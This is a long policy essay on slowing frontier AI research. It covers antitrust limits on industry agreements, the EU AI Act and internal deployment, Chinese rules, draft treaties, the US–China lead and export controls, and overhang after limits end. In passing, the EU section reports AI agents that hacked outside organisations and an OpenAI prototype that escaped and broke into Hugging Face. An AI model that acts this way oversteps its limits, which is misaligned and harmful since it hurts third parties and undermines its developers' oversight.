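AI companies could defend an agreement to slow down by arguing that its purpose was to prevent a catastrophe, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price for a job. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Court held that this was no defence, because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. Judges may consider whether an agreement harms competition, but not whether competition is a bad idea in that industry.

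This is awkward for AI developers, since their case for a joint slowdown is that competition between them is dangerous. They would do better to argue that a particular agreement makes competition work. Common tests and shared incident reports, for example, let customers compare products, and each company can still release its model when it likes. Courts judge many such arrangements by weighing their effects, an approach called the rule of reason. A common waiting period or cap is harder to present as helping competition, because its purpose is delay.

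A court might make an exception if the danger were extinction, but nobody has tested the 1978 ruling against stakes of that size. A company's lawyers would be unlikely to recommend relying on one. Lawfare argues that even perceived antitrust risk discourages companies from working together on safety. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

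#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and company board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits and reports that later legislation remains possible.

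The accord is only "morally binding," so a company can ignore it. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, confirmed that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments concern how carefully companies check their models, and none of the reported terms sets a research cap or a waiting period.

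The accord may have some limited legal effect. A company that publicly promised independent audits and then didn't hold them could face a claim that it had deceived its customers or shareholders. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Without Congress, though, a president who tried to turn it into a general regulation would face the same doubts about authority as before.

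The accord also would not protect companies that used it as a forum to agree on a slower pace. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had jointly propped up petrol prices pointed out that federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme.

#### What government approval could change

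The mildest form of approval is guidance. Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The department can also review a specific plan in advance and say whether it intends to sue. Either step would reassure companies, but neither would stop a customer or a state from suing, and a new administration could reverse either.

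The Defense Production Act offers companies stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. In 2020 the government used this procedure to let companies coordinate the supply of masks and other medical goods during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to increase supply, so an agreement to delay AI models would be a new use, and the companies' opponents would say that it reversed the procedure's purpose. But because the agreement would be voluntary, it seems less vulnerable to the major questions doctrine than a compulsory cap under the same Act.

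Congress could settle the antitrust question with an explicit exemption for named kinds of agreement, supervised by an agency. A compulsory limit would mostly remove the need for an exemption, because companies that obey the same law are not making an agreement with each other. This is also true of state law, so if SB 27 passed and survived in court, it would give developers a common limit without an antitrust problem.

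Companies may also ask for such a law together. Since *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court has held that competitors don't violate the Sherman Act by jointly lobbying the government, even for rules that would restrain competition. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore bring Congress a shared draft specifying the length of the wait and the size of the cap. They would be wise not to promise one another to follow it before it passed.

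## What do European, Chinese and international law allow?

No European Union or Chinese law, and no treaty, caps the compute a developer may use for research or makes it wait before using its own model. Governments could adopt such limits, since international law leaves each state largely free to regulate companies on its own territory. The EU has strong powers over the largest developers, but those powers mostly cover models that reach its market.

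### The EU's threshold and powers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

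Developers may still train and use a model above 10^25 FLOP, but they have extra duties. They must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (partly by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The developer can argue that its large model is harmless, and the Commission can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. The Commission can also change the threshold without full parliamentary approval (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). It could therefore lower the threshold as algorithms improve, or raise it. A tenfold increase would remove the presumption for most Claude models released in 2026.

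Developers have had these duties since August 2025, though for models released before that date they have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can now demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

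A European Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This power concerns a model's availability on the European market. A developer that could no longer sell a model in Europe would earn less, which would weaken its revenue loop, but its researchers in California could still use the model to build the next one.

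The EU has since delayed other parts of the Act. Some duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the EU was negotiating the changes, explained that the delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

So far, the Commission has used those powers only to ask questions. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, what they had changed in response, and whether new models were harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

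The Commission may not have enough staff to do much more. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's 11-week study of Anthropic alone took about two and a half full-time staff, so 36 people could investigate a few incidents but probably could not audit every large developer's compute every two weeks. Pour Demain, an advocacy group, recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030, according to Lawfare.

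### Does the Act cover models that only their developer uses?

The research loop depends on internal deployment, which can last for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo (2025) considers it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers this period, and sets out the arguments on both sides in the legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*.

Suppose a developer turns an unreleased model into a coding agent and gives it to its engineers in San Francisco and Dublin. The EU AI Act seems to cover the agent in Dublin, because it applies to AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU, and its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use".

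The EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply to models rather than systems, and they begin when a developer places a model on the market. A model available only to a company's own staff would not ordinarily be described as on the market, but the Act's preamble says it counts as such if the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument for covering internal use, because a model needs tools and permissions to do research, and adding them turns it into a system. Otherwise the Act would cover weaker, specialised systems that a company uses internally but not its most capable general-purpose models.

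But the same passage of the preamble exempts a model that a developer uses for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its research is such a process. The Commission could reply that a model that helps build the developer's next product is essential to providing it.

The Act also exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because the preamble treats product-oriented research separately. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction and defines scientific research as small experiments under controlled conditions. By that standard, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, while a general-purpose model that makes the company's training runs more efficient would not. But some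 pure science is done on a huge scale, as at the CERN particle accelerator, and a discovery made for its own sake may end up in a company's next product.

Whether the Act applies also depends on location. It might apply if the developer in the example gave the agent only to its staff in San Francisco but employees in Dublin used the agent's research. If neither the agent nor its research reached Europe, the Act probably would not apply, at least until the developer wanted to release the model there. A company could avoid the question by keeping its newest model away from its European offices.

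Another problem is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model is put on the market or into service, which could cover the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Tests "in real world conditions" are not exempt, but the Act defines these as tests of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape doesn't obviously qualify. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the cases raised the question of whether the exemption applies.

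For models that the EU's AI Act covers, developers' duties start before release. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must report how they have used a model to develop other models, and should continue developing or using it only if they find the risks acceptable.

Even on the broadest reading, a developer would have to assess and reduce the risks of using a new model in research, but it would not have to wait or use less compute. The Commission might order a delay to reduce one model's risk if its evaluation raised serious and well-founded concerns, but it could not make such a delay a standing rule for every new model. For that, the EU would have to amend the Act, which took about three years to pass.

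### Chinese rules

Chinese law mainly regulates AI at the point when a company offers it to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service in mainland China must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials can delay a launch until they are satisfied.

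A technical standard describes the tests. Among other things, the company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The questions mostly concern banned political content, discrimination and other unlawful material, so a model that is very good at AI research could still pass easily.

China's 2023 rules explicitly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so the position on internal use is clearer than in Europe. Under these rules, a Chinese developer can use a new model to build its successor on the day training ends. Chinese law sets no limit on how much compute it can use, although American export controls limit its supply of chips.

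On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. These standards could cover training and internal use, which the 2023 rules leave out. For now this is a plan to write rules, and the Chinese government put a general AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and again in 2024 without publishing a draft.

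### A treaty to stop the research

Some researchers have already drafted the text of an international agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It sets these limits on training:

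| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but not improve them much.

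Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s at full speed take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a banned run on unmonitored chips would be very slow.

The draft would also ban research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual gain in efficiency. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need less than 10^22 in a little over four years, so its developer would not have to report it. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the limits effective.

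This would break the research loop instead of slowing it. The limits the AI Futures Project has proposed for the United States would let research continue. If governments wrote those limits into a treaty, it might restrict every leading developer to using 5% of its compute for capabilities research, or to using only models at least nine months old. Countries would give up less, so they might agree sooner. But inspectors would have to judge what each computing job was for, whereas under the stricter draft they could treat any unapproved large training run as a breach.

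Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a narrower measure, a "compute pause button" that would let governments stop very large training runs. They describe tools for this, such as chips with built-in limits, a register of chip owners, and licences or quotas for making and selling chips, but they don't set out the terms of a treaty. Their example thresholds are 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. Such a cluster would contain about 100,000 H100s, over 6,000 times as many as the stricter draft would leave unmonitored.

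Research on algorithms would remain allowed, and an expert panel would lower the threshold whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. This is less intrusive than a ban, but the panel would always be reacting to past progress, and a lower threshold means more clusters to watch.

### What a treaty needs in order to work

Treaties bind states, not companies, so each government would have to pass its own law against the work a treaty forbids. The United States did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention with a statute in 1998. Scher and colleagues propose requiring every country to have an agency that deters banned research with penalties. An American president would also need the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify such a treaty.

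Governments would then want to inspect one another. Under the draft, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But every member of an executive council would have to approve each inspection. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. To make up for this, the draft relies on both countries' intelligence agencies and on asylum for whistleblowers. A veto would look suspicious, but the other country still wouldn't know what was in the building.

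When one party seriously breaches a treaty, the others usually stop complying too. In an agreement about the pace of AI, that would restart the race, so governments would need other penalties. The draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware, even in countries that never joined.

This is legally the weakest part of the draft. It relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which the Charter describes as a response to an armed attack. Some governments argue that they may also strike first when an attack is imminent. Few would accept that a data centre counts as an imminent attack, and a treaty between some states cannot override the Charter or take away other states' rights. The Security Council could authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, including Russia, could veto that.

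A country could leave the agreement by giving 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still face military action afterwards if it pursued superintelligence. The longer notice period gives other countries time to respond, but a government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to give up its chips first. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

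Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this and suggest starting with transparency and measures to build trust.

### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have taken a very early step of that kind. During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement refers to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term does not mean that the two countries discussed limits on superintelligence.

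*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that officials had also discussed sharing information about risks and warning each other early. An incident reporting channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because each government could explain the incident before the other retaliated. It doesn't require either country to slow AI development, or even to report how much compute its developers use.

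Cold War history is somewhat encouraging. Washington and Moscow agreed on their nuclear hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test less than two months later. But they had been negotiating over a test ban for years, and outsiders could detect most of the tests the treaty banned. The United States and China are not negotiating a comparable draft agreement on AI, and a few researchers using a new model are much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

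The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, has more signatories but no stronger commitments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call sets no speed limit, though shared alerts might one day help governments decide when to tighten one.

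The only binding treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in 2024. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than limiting the speed of AI development. It largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it does not cover most of the research loop.

The EU is pursuing a broader agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that officials in Brussels think their chances have improved since Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and several advocacy groups have asked EU leaders to support it. The same groups want the EU to build its own ability to check what developers report about their compute, an ability that any later limit on compute would require.

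## Would rivals take the lead, or progress catch up later?

Without a treaty, American limits would bind only American developers, and China is unlikely to sign a treaty that keeps it permanently in second place, as Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Critics therefore expect Chinese companies to overtake American ones. Another worry is that the slowdown would end in a sudden jump if companies could recover all their lost progress within months of a limit being lifted.

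### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared it with publicly available closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

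The same Kimi model looks much further behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A reader replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* pointed out that GPT-5.5 Pro had passed Kimi's score on that index six months before Kimi came out. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

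Government testers get similar results. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking, where open-weight models trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by four to seven months in July 2026. The gap has stayed about the same since. Import AI (2026) reported that the July gap was somewhat larger on long tasks, which may be a better guide to research ability than short ones.

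Six months is a reasonable central estimate of the American lead, though three and eight are both defensible. All these comparisons use released models, and American companies also have stronger internal ones. Brinton estimates that Anthropic's best internal model was about five points ahead of its best public one for much of 2026. In Epoch AI's data for early 2026, an average gap of eight points corresponded to a lag of four months, so five points might add two or three months to the American lead, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

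### Does an advantage in chips make pacing affordable?

If a cap made American progress three times slower and Chinese companies kept their present pace, the Chinese companies would gain two thirds of a month every month. They would close a six-month lead in nine months and a three-month lead in four and a half. Many people reject a slowdown by one country because of calculations like this. josefely (2026) uses game theory in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* to explain why it wouldn't work. Abu Baker thinks a pause of about a month would be safe, since the lead is several times longer.

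In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought in October 2026, Parrack argued that the American lead in chips matters more than the lead in research. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only how far it would set the United States back in its rivalry with China. The United States has about nine times China's AI compute, an advantage that Parrack thinks is worth years, compared with a few months for the research lead.

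A leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5) when both companies have equally good models. So even if the American company used up some of its lead on safety and security, it could match the Chinese company's research with a fraction of its own chips. Or it could use twice as much compute on research as its rival, extend its lead, and still have chips left over.

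Those spare chips could run AI for businesses and the military. If China put half its compute into research and one American project matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China. If three American companies each matched it, the United States would have 15 times as much left. Parrack adds that pacing may slow overall progress only a little, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

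Nine to one is within the range of other estimates. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of the world's AI compute and China 12%, or about six to one. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the ratio at roughly seven to one in November 2026.

But the argument supports a moderate cap better than a strict one. Suppose the Chinese developer uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, like the American company in Dean and Larsen's example. An American company with 3.5 times as many chips can match that amount of research compute by using 18% of its own. Dean and Larsen's 15% cap is slightly stricter than that, and the AI Futures Project's August proposal, which would leave at most 5%, is much stricter.

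Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling compute could make a large difference. If the biggest American developer owned a fifth of US AI compute, it would have 1.8 times as much as all of China. To match a single Chinese project that used 64% of China's compute for research, the developer would have to use 36% of its own, twice as much as before. China would struggle to pool everything, because its companies also have customers to serve and use many kinds of chips. But its government could probably order companies to merge their research programmes more easily than the US government could, and American companies that combined their research voluntarily would have to consider antitrust law.

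The United States could lose its lead by accident because nobody can measure it precisely. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October, so a government that judged China by its public models could be relying on information three months old. If the lead were really three months and American progress had slowed threefold, most of the lead would disappear during those three months.

American companies could regain the lead if they still had more chips, unless China had already used its lead to automate AI research and was pulling away. It is also unclear how much harm a short Chinese lead would do. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities matter, how large a lead has to be, and why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances.

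### What have export controls done?

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in 2025 that export controls matter far more to the race than safety rules do. As Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises the numbers, safety rules would add at most 1% or 2% to the cost of training, while the United States could have anywhere from 1.7 to 30 times China's compute, depending on export policy. A research cap would be a much larger handicap than safety rules, so whether the country could adopt one without losing its lead depends heavily on export controls.

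The table applies those ratios to Parrack's comparison of companies. It assumes that a single company's advantage changes in proportion to the national advantage, and that the Chinese company uses 64% of its compute for research.

| American compute relative to China's | Leading American company relative to its Chinese rival | Share of compute it needs to match the rival's research |
|---|---|---|
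| 1.7 times | 0.7 times | 97% |
| 9 times | 3.5 times | 18% |
| 30 times | 12 times | 5.5% |

If controls were weak, an American company would need nearly all its chips just to keep up, leaving no room for a cap. Very strong controls would let it keep up under a cap close to the AI Futures Project's 5%.

Export controls have clearly made advanced chips scarcer in China, but Brookings, a think tank, attributes the shortage at Chinese AI companies to a lack of capital as well. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025 alone. According to RAND, the shortage does not prevent Chinese companies from training strong models, since even American companies use only a fraction of their compute for training, but it does leave Chinese companies less able to try many approaches, serve customers widely and sell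 AI services abroad.

Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says that a larger share of chips from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, are faulty than of those from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. SMIC's working chips also perform worse. TSMC's advantage depends on extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. The group expects SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, and Chinese developers to rely partly on smuggled chips and wafers.

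Companies can also get around the controls by using chips in other countries. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, estimates that count only chips inside China understate what Chinese developers can use. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire concluded that China was becoming more dependent on American technology as it tried to stay six to eight months behind.

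Anthropic wants tighter controls and has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States defends its compute advantage, and in the other, Chinese companies use loopholes to catch up. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, but the table suggests that a government planning a strict cap would need tight controls for its own reasons.

### Would Chinese companies slow down too?

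The AI Futures Project argues that a purely American limit would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to train on and worse American algorithms and models to steal.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. They distinguish what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what those companies get from the United States through smuggled chips, stolen secrets, returning employees and distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

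There is a lot of evidence of distillation. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, which it says used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which collects these figures, notes that nobody has independently verified these allegations. McGuire adds that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude.

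It is much harder to tell how much of China's progress comes from copying. SCSP, a think tank, acknowledges real Chinese advances in engineering and says that benchmark scores cannot separate them from the effects of distillation. When Kimi K3 did badly on hacking tests in July, The Decoder thought the result supported the allegations of copying, since American developers block many hacking requests, which may leave less to copy in that area. But the weakness didn't last long. In AISI's tests, K3.1 Pro, released three months later, was about as good at hacking as an American model from June.

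If Chinese companies can innovate alone, they could overtake a slowed American industry. If copying can bring a company level with the leader but not past it, the company can pull ahead only by doing faster research than the leader. The table shows how far ahead it would get each year, in months of progress at today's pace.

| Share of today's pace a Chinese company could keep up alone | American progress 2 times slower | 3 times slower | 6 times slower |
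|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Stays behind | Stays behind | 1 month |
| 50% | Stays level | 2 months | 4 months |
| 75% | 3 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |

Nobody has measured how fast a Chinese company would progress compared with American companies that had not slowed down. Under the illustrative formula used for compute cuts, a Chinese company with equally good researchers but 3.5 times less compute would progress about 2.6 times more slowly, or at about 40% of their pace. It would then gain less than a month a year on American companies that had slowed threefold, and nearly three months a year if they had slowed sixfold. A moderate American slowdown might therefore let China take the lead but not get far ahead.

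A company six months behind would also still have six months of American work to copy, so it could keep up its full pace for a while after the Americans slowed. The AI Futures Project's argument is a better reason to think China would not get far ahead than to think the gap would stay the same.

Theft could end the United States' lead overnight, with or without a cap. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, reports that a cybersecurity start-up broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts, and expects a government's hackers to do far better. If China's hackers stole an AI system that could automate research, the United States would have paid for China's most important advance. Parrack therefore counts the time to improve security as one of the benefits of pacing. Anthropic used its training delay partly to improve security.

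Some technology already moves from China to the United States. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) found prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models. If a rule kept American researchers from using their own company's models for nine months, they could instead download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only about three to six months behind the best public models. To slow them down, a wait that long would have to cover every model they use, whoever made it.

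### What happens when a limit ends?

Suppose a government forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP for two years. Companies keep buying chips, so the largest run they could afford grows threefold a year. Their algorithms also become three times as efficient each year. A run's effective size is its compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency, so it grows ninefold a year without the ban and threefold with it.

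After two years, companies can train models with an effective size of nine, when they would otherwise have reached 81. This ninefold gap is the overhang. The companies already have the chips to close it, and only the law prevents them from doing so.

The table compares three ways of ending the ceiling, assuming that a training run takes three months and that a company can use its extra chips at full efficiency.

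| Years since the start | No ceiling | Lifted at once after two years | Raised 1.7-fold every three months after two years | Raised 1.3-fold every three months after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2¼ | 140 | 140 | 21 | 16 |
| 3 | 730 | 730 | 240 | 81 |
| 4 | 6,600 | 6,600 | 6,600 | 730 |

If the government lifts the ceiling all at once, companies make 15 months of normal progress in three months and catch up to where they would have been without it. If it raises the ceiling 1.7-fold each quarter, they still catch up, but over two years, with progress one and a half times as fast as usual. If it raises the ceiling 1.3-fold each quarter, progress returns to its normal speed but stays a year behind.

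AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies two conditions for a rebound like the one in the third column. First, the limit must end suddenly or companies must evade it. Second, progress must be able to return largely to where it would have been without the limit.

Progress probably can't catch up completely. A company learns from each training run how to do the next, larger one, so a jump from 10^26 to almost 10^27 FLOP would go less well without the runs in between. Companies with weaker models would also have earned less, attracted less investment and had less help from AI in research. But they would have had two years of experiments below the ceiling. AI Impacts expects the result to lie somewhere between a full return to the old path and resuming at the old speed without catching up, but doesn't know where, and doubts that there is a good historical comparison.

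A limit can end suddenly if the law behind it expires, a court strikes it down, or a new government repeals it. SB 27 could lose force in a day if a judge blocked it or Congress overrode it. A government alarmed by a rival's success might also drop a limit, much as the United States hurried into space after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Both objections would then apply, because China would have caught up during the slowdown and a rushed American rebound would follow.

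#### A fixed pause or a rising limit?

A fixed pause is easy to understand and check, but companies know when it will end and can prepare by buying chips and planning their next runs. It also makes poor use of time if it begins too early. AI Impacts argues that time is more valuable when models are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study the systems that matter and governments can see more clearly what to do. If two years without progress were followed by a sudden jump, society would have very little time at that stage.

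If a ceiling rises from the start, repealing it causes a smaller jump in the size of training runs. In the example, a ceiling that rose 1.7-fold each year would allow runs of 3 × 10^26 FLOP after two years, so a sudden repeal would allow a threefold increase instead of a ninefold one. The rising ceiling would also delay progress by only six months instead of a year. A legislature that wanted a longer delay could keep the ceiling fixed for longer, but would need to decide in advance how to raise it afterwards. AI Impacts recommends this kind of planning, or a policy without a fixed end, such as safety tests for every large run.

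Gradual increases work only if the law stays in force long enough for them to happen. Writing the schedule into the original law might help, because companies could plan around it and would have less reason to lobby for an abrupt repeal.

#### Why a research cap leaves less to release

A research cap slows work on algorithms, which a ceiling on training runs barely affects, so companies have fewer improvements ready to apply at full scale when the cap ends. Dean and Larsen's 15% cap roughly halves research effort. After two years of it, algorithms would be perhaps three to five times as efficient as at the start, instead of nine times, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

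| Two-year limit | Effective size just before it ends | Soon after it ends | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training runs | 9 | 81 | None |
| 15% cap on research compute | 6 to 10 | 26 to 44 | 3 to 6 months |
| Complete pause in capabilities research | 1 | 9 | 1 year |

These figures assume the worst case, in which companies can immediately use all their chips for research again. Even then, a company that had worked under a cap would be three to six months behind. Some of that delay would disappear later, because the easier ideas its researchers had missed would still be there to find.

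When the cap ended, the effective size of training runs would still jump about 4.3-fold, because chips would move back from customers to research. A company that had spent two years adding chips for its customers could also use them to quickly assign a great many AI agents to research. A reader of the AI Impacts essay estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run. A regulator can avoid these sudden increases by raising the cap in small steps instead of abolishing it at once.

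## Could slowing AI do more harm than good?

Even if a slowdown preserved the American lead and ended smoothly, people would wait longer for whatever good AI can do. Amodei, who wants to slow down, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A badly designed limit could also concentrate power or stop developers from learning how their models fail.

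### What does a year of delay cost?

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues for speeding up AI, largely because billions of people alive today would get better medicine and become richer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) quantifies a similar argument, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If the only choices were to build it now or never, building it would then increase people's average remaining lifespan unless the chance of it killing everyone was above 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold would be 33%.

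Most proposals for slowing AI would delay superintelligence rather than give it up. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay means 60 million more deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.75 points. If superintelligence would prevent only a third of deaths in its first year, because new drugs still need trials and factories, the threshold falls to 0.25 points.

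Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a similar calculation and also considers future generations. They lose from a delay only if something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation in the meantime. Carlsmith puts that risk at about 0.1% a year. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would therefore have to reduce the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future people get. He thinks a reduction of that size would be quite easy to achieve for at least the first few years.

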